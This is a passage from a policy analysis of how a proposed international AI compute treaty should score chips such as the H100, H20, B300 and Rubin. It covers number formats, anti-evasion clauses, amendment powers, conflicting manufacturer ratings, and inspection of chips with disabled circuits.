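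A rule that scores AI chips on a single number format can undercount them even when nobody is trying to evade it. In 2020 a drafter might sensibly have chosen 8-bit integers, since both the A100 and later the H100 were fast at them. NVIDIA then dropped most of that capability from the B300. A board of eight B300s lists 3,000 trillion sparse 8-bit integer operations per second, compared with 72,000 trillion for a board of eight B200s, the previous model. A B300 scored on that format alone would have a TPP of 1,500, about a tenth of an H100's. Chipmakers may also come to neglect the format that today's draft names. NVIDIA's next chip, Rubin, has a preliminary rating of 4,000 trillion dense operations per second in FP16 and 17,500 trillion in FP8, more than four times as many, although FP8 numbers are only half as long. Rubin counts as 4.0 H100s by its FP16 score and 8.8 by its highest score.

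### Clauses on purpose and on design

The article advises drafters to state a rule's purpose in its text, so that courts read doubtful words in that light, but it acknowledges that there is little evidence on whether such clauses work. A purpose clause would probably help even less in a treaty, because international law already tells states to read treaties in the light of their object and purpose, and that did not stop the Soviet missile. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council, rather than an ordinary court, would have the final say in disputes about a definition. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Still, a purpose clause would give the technical body a basis for re-scoring a chip that meets the formula but defeats its purpose.

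A clause against designing chips to avoid coverage would go further. Article V of the draft already forbids states to split up or reassign chips to evade consolidation, but it doesn't mention designing chips with low scores. A drafter could add: "A chip that its maker has altered in order to lower its score counts at the score of the original." The H20 would be an easy case, since NVIDIA built it on the H100's die. Other cases would depend on the maker's motive. The TPU v6e has little memory for its speed, and Google had commercial reasons for that. A Chinese firm that designs an inference chip with slow arithmetic and a lot of memory may be saving money, avoiding the treaty or both, and an inspector couldn't tell which by examining the chip.

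The clause could instead depend on a chip's measured performance, which is easier to prove than its designer's motives. The technical body would run a fixed set of training jobs on each new model and raise the score of any chip that does, say, at least one and a half times the work its TPP implies. By the estimates above, the H20 does about 2.6 times as much reinforcement learning as its TPP implies, so its score would go up. The H200 does 1.27 times as much and would keep its score. The reference jobs are also a proxy, and designers would tune chips for them, but a hidden or rotating set would make that harder. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues for this kind of arrangement in AI oversight generally. It says the usual remedy of replacing each worn-out metric with a better one means always trying to catch up, and it calls for systems that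 can detect when their own instruments are failing.

### Lists of named models

A list of chips and their point values means inspectors don't have to do the arithmetic. If the annex states that a B300 counts as 54,000 points, nobody has to argue about sparsity or number formats. But a list doesn't cover products that don't exist yet, which is the same weakness that made the home-recording law fail.

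The Washington Naval Treaty named the ships that each navy had to scrap and limited the rest by tonnage. A compute treaty could similarly list fixed scores for the chip models on sale at signing and use the formula for all others. Owners would gain nothing from having a chip left off the list, because the formula would still count it. If the treaty covered only listed chips, as under the list rule, every manufacturer would have a reason to bring out a new model number.

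### Changing the definitions

In an emergency, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, can change the training thresholds, the size of covered clusters and the boundaries of restricted research for thirty days. After that, the Executive Council has to approve the change. On a plain reading, this power does not cover the unit, and the Director-General can only propose a new definition of it.

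If the treaty used the compute rule and the Director-General discovered warehouses with 100 H20s each, the emergency power would have a gap, because it could lower the size limit but could not add memory to the formula. The limit would have to fall to about 33,000 points to reduce the exempt number of H20s from 106 to 13, and every other owner would then be allowed only two exempt H100s. Extending the emergency power to cover each chip model's score would let the Director-General deal with the H20 alone.

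The thirty days also fit badly with domestic law. In the United States, a new regulation normally goes through a long public comment period and then takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication. An emergency change would therefore lapse at about the time it became binding on American companies. US agencies can waive the wait for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023, when its new chip rule took effect less than a week after the announcement. The treaty should require each member to have such a procedure ready.

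After thirty days, a state whose companies profit from a badly scored chip can veto the correction. The drafters could instead let a new score stand unless the whole council votes it down, which is how the World Trade Organization adopts its dispute rulings. The United States and China may well refuse to sign on those terms, since each would give up its veto over the scores of its own chips.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) calls the view that fast technology needs fast rules "deeply intuitive, widely held, and often wrong". Owners do have a claim to stability. A laboratory that lawfully bought 15 H100s would be in breach overnight if the limit dropped to eight. The draft's 120 days for moving chips run only from the treaty's entry into force, so each later change needs its own grace period. But scepticism about fast rules is hard to defend for chips, because designers found ways around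 the American limits within months.

### Whose rating counts

Some of the figures in the tables above would have been different if they had come from another source. A chip's figure can be the rating its maker declares for the product, the rating all of its silicon could reach, or the result of a bench test.

Declared ratings can vary by source, sometimes enough to change how many chips are exempt. One version of NVIDIA's H100 datasheet, distributed by a reseller, gives 2,000 trillion sparse FP16 operations per second, while the current product page gives 1,979 trillion. The higher figure makes an H100 worth 16,000 points, so two servers total 256,000 and exceed the limit that MIRI wrote to exempt them. For the slower PCIe card, the two sources give 1,600 and 1,513 trillion, which exempt 19 and 20 cards respectively. SemiAnalysis put the Ascend 910C at 780 trillion operations per second,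 slightly above the figure from Huawei's engineers, which lowers the number of exempt chips from 21 to 20. One version of the DGX B300 datasheet from NVIDIA (2025) gives the eight-chip server 64 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and another gives it 62 TB/s.

The same chip can also have two valid ratings. In a technical post, NVIDIA describes the chip used in the B300 as having 160 processing blocks, 15,000 trillion dense FP4 operations per second and 288 GB of memory. The GB300 rack uses that rating, which scores 60,000 points per chip. The eight-chip B300 board is rated at 13,500 trillion operations per chip, which scores 54,000 points, and has 2.1 TB of memory in total, or about 263 GB per chip. An owner may keep four chips at either rating, but across a national register of 100,000 chips the difference is about 38,000 H100-equivalents. Registers should therefore record the full part number, not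 just the chip's name, and the annex should fix one score for each part number.

A treaty count needs a more reliable source than a manufacturer's web page. NVIDIA's post lists eight memory stacks, each 12 layers high, but a correction at the bottom refers to 12 stacks. NVIDIA also marks its Rubin specifications as preliminary and subject to change. Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on the training compute that companies report and have no independent technical way to check it. A treaty between rivals would need signed declarations to the technical body, with penalties for false ones.

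An owner can make a chip run slowly on purpose, so a slow test result should never lower the chip's score. A result above the declared rate proves the declaration false, so it should be able to raise the score.

### A chip with parts switched off

Manufacturers routinely sell chips with some circuits disabled. On an H100's die, 132 of the 144 processing blocks are active, mainly because some blocks on most dies have defects and NVIDIA wants every unit to perform alike. If the treaty counted all 144 blocks at the same clock speed, an H100 would have 17,263 points, and an owner could keep only 14 H100s. That would penalise ordinary owners for blocks that in many cases never worked.

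The H20 is harder to score. It has the same die as the H100, and software reportedly detects 78 active blocks on it. At the H100's speed per block, those 78 would do about 584 trillion FP16 operations per second, but the H20 is rated at 148 trillion, so NVIDIA must have slowed the active blocks as well as disabling the others. The limit allows 106 H20s if each is scored by its declared rating, but 14 if each is scored by its whole die. The choice of rating matters about as much as the choice between the compute rule and the memory rule.

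An inspector wants to know whether anyone could switch the disabled circuits back on. Chipmakers can disable a block permanently by blowing fuses on the die, or they can limit it in firmware, which someone with the right signing keys can replace.

| Evidence | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Part number | Which product the maker says this is, and so its declared score and memory | Whether the chip matches its label |
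| Production records | How many blocks passed the factory's tests, which fuses the maker blew, how many units it shipped | Whether the records are genuine |
| Test run | That the chip reaches at least a certain speed and holds at least a certain amount of data | Whether it has capacity that firmware is hiding |

Part numbers are the weakest of these against a determined state. Measuring the die wouldn't expose an H100 with an H20's label, because the dies are identical. A test run would, unless the owner had also loaded firmware to slow the chip during the inspection.

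Production records can show whether a chip has hidden capacity, because factories test each die and sort it by how many blocks work. If H100s from the same production line need only 12 spare blocks, a product with 66 blocks disabled probably has dozens of working ones among them, and the records would show this. How far to trust the records depends on who keeps them. TSMC in Taiwan holds much of the paperwork for NVIDIA's chips, and it keeps its own books and has other customers. A state that owns both the designer and the factory can falsify the records, but the forged yields would have to match the number of wafers that inspectors counted going through the plant.

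In a test run, inspectors would multiply large matrices in every number format at the highest power the chip allows, using their own copy of the firmware. To check memory, they would fill the declared capacity with a known pattern and read it back. They don't need to test every chip. If a tenth of a large stock is faster than declared, 30 chips picked at random will include at least one of the faster chips 96% of the time. A laboratory could also cut open a few chips and look for blown fuses.

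The H100 already has counters that record the operations it performs, but Ansari notes that NVIDIA built them for debugging and that firmware can reach them, so they may not be reliable enough to replace ratings. According to the literature he reviews, purpose-built meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and it would take another four years before enough chips had them. He argues that treaties should require hardware that shows when somebody has tampered with it, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than wait for hardware that nobody can tamper with.

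That standard also suits disabled circuits. Cut-down chips would keep their lower score only if the maker showed that it had blown the fuses, sampling confirmed this, and the chips stayed under seal or open to repeat tests. For the H20s already in private hands, NVIDIA could settle the matter by telling the technical body how it slowed them down.
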